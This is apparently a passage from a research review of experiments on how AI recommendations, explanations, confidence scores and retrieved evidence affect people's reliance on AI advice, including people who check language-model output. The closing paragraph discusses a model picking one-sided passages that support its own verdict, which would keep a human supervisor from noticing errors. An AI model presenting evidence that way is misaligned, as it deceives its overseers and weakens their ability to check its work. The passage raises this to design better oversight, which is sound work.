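Tatasciore and colleagues also combined six experiments with the vehicle task. On average, fuller reasons improved discrimination, sped up correct decisions, lowered workload ratings and raised trust. People accepted more right advice but did not reliably reject more wrong advice. This is good evidence that reasons can help people use a recommender, but much weaker evidence that they help people catch its mistakes. All six experiments came from the same research group and used very similar tasks.

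Rodriguez (2023), in *"Good Enough" Agents*, varied both explanations and people's control over how a recommender worked in two studies with 526 and 529 people. Either feature could lead people to trust the recommender too much. A less reliable recommender reduced this problem because people used their own judgement more, but deliberately giving people worse advice is a poor way to encourage that.

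### Explanations that persuade

In the vehicle task, reasons at least helped people recognise correct advice. Other explanations make people more likely to accept advice whether it is right or wrong. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), an influential early study, demonstrated this by testing about 100 people with each of several displays. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI system was correct on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions.

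Everyone who received advice also saw the system's confidence score, and some saw an explanation. On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% with advice and a confidence score, and 88% when they also saw an explanation of the system's answer. No type of explanation, even one written by a person, significantly improved accuracy over advice with a confidence score in any of the three tasks. Nobody saw advice without a confidence score, so it is not possible to tell from this experiment how much the scores contributed.

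For the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the system's answer made people more accurate when the answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. This pattern would be expected if explanations made people accept the system's answers more often without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. For the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by about five points when the system was wrong. Most people could spot the system's mistakes on those reviews unaided, so they may have learned to be wary of it.

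The explanations highlighted words in the reviews that supported the system's verdict. A mixed review contains both praise and criticism, so it has words that support either verdict. The highlighted words are real evidence, but readers learn little about whether the verdict is right when only one side is highlighted.

The study also tested highlighting the best evidence for both answers whenever the system's confidence was low, which covered seven of its eight mistakes on each set of reviews. People agreed with the system less in these cases, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve.

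An explanation can both help and mislead the same person. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to classify prices with advice from an AI system and showed some of them which features had influenced each recommendation. They counted how often people changed a correct first answer to follow wrong advice.

In their analysis, explanations directly reduced these harmful switches. But explanations also made the system seem more transparent, which was associated with greater trust in its competence and a stronger sense that it was responsible for the decision. Both of these perceptions were associated with more harmful switches. The researchers found no comparable effects on how often right advice led people to correct a wrong first answer.

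The balance between the two effects may vary from task to task, which could explain why experiments on explanations have produced conflicting results. However, the evidence that the harmful route is causal is limited, because Matschak and colleagues randomly assigned explanations but not trust or the sense of responsibility. People who already tended to follow advice may also have been more inclined to trust the system and hold it responsible.

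### Verdicts and evidence for people checking language models

Companies often ask people to check what language models write, and another AI system can help by giving its verdict on a claim, explaining that verdict, or supplying only evidence. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared these options in ten experiments in which people rated whether AI-written sentences were factually correct.

Search results and selected pieces of evidence helped people without making them over-rely on the assistant. Displays that also included the assistant's verdict and confidence caused overreliance. People checking a sentence with evidence alone have to compare it with a source to reach an answer, but they can skip that comparison when the display gives them a verdict.

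The assistant's confidence was still useful when the researchers used it to combine AI and human ratings instead of simply showing it to people. The combined ratings were more accurate than those of either the AI system or the people alone. Confidence scores may therefore be more helpful for deciding which cases a person should judge than for influencing that person's judgement. Using scores this way also avoids relying on people to adjust their acceptance of advice by the right amount, which participants in the vehicle task failed to do.

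Evidence also has drawbacks. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked an AI system's answers about documents using either the document alone, passages retrieved from it by a search tool, or a language model's explanation. People with the explanation accepted more answers and missed more errors than people with only the document. They also put more trust in the system that had produced the answers, though they did not trust the explanation more than others trusted the document or the passages.

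People shown the retrieved passages accepted fewer answers and tended to reject some correct ones. The researchers suspect that people rejected an answer when the passages did not contain enough to confirm it, which would be a mistake if the missing support was elsewhere in the document. Passages can therefore shift c towards rejection without improving d′, much as the extra hazards did in the second convoy experiment.

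Kim and colleagues likewise found more reliance on wrong answers with explanations and less with sources.

An assistant can also offer more than one possible answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence, of which the model answered only 46 correctly. Showing people the model's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on those 46 questions and by 5.3 points on the other 76, though the smaller gain could be due to chance.

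That is an average gain of about 10 points if each question counts equally, even though the model was wrong more often than right. People seem to have recognised good suggestions without being misled by bad ones, so the gain seems to come more from judging suggestions better than from accepting more of them. A second answer gives people something to compare, and it may be right when the first is wrong. It cannot help much when both are wrong, and the experiment does not clearly show that people became better at correcting the model's mistakes.

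How evidence is selected also affects how far a supervisor can rely on it. If a model picks passages to support a verdict it has already reached, they may be as one-sided as the highlighted words in the reviews. The supervisor would then have little chance of noticing a wrong verdict, even if every quotation were accurate. A safer design would search for passages both for and against the claim, and let the supervisor open the full source when the passages don't settle the question. An experiment could test this by giving everyone the same verdicts and number of passages, and varying only whether the search looked for supporting passages or for both kinds.
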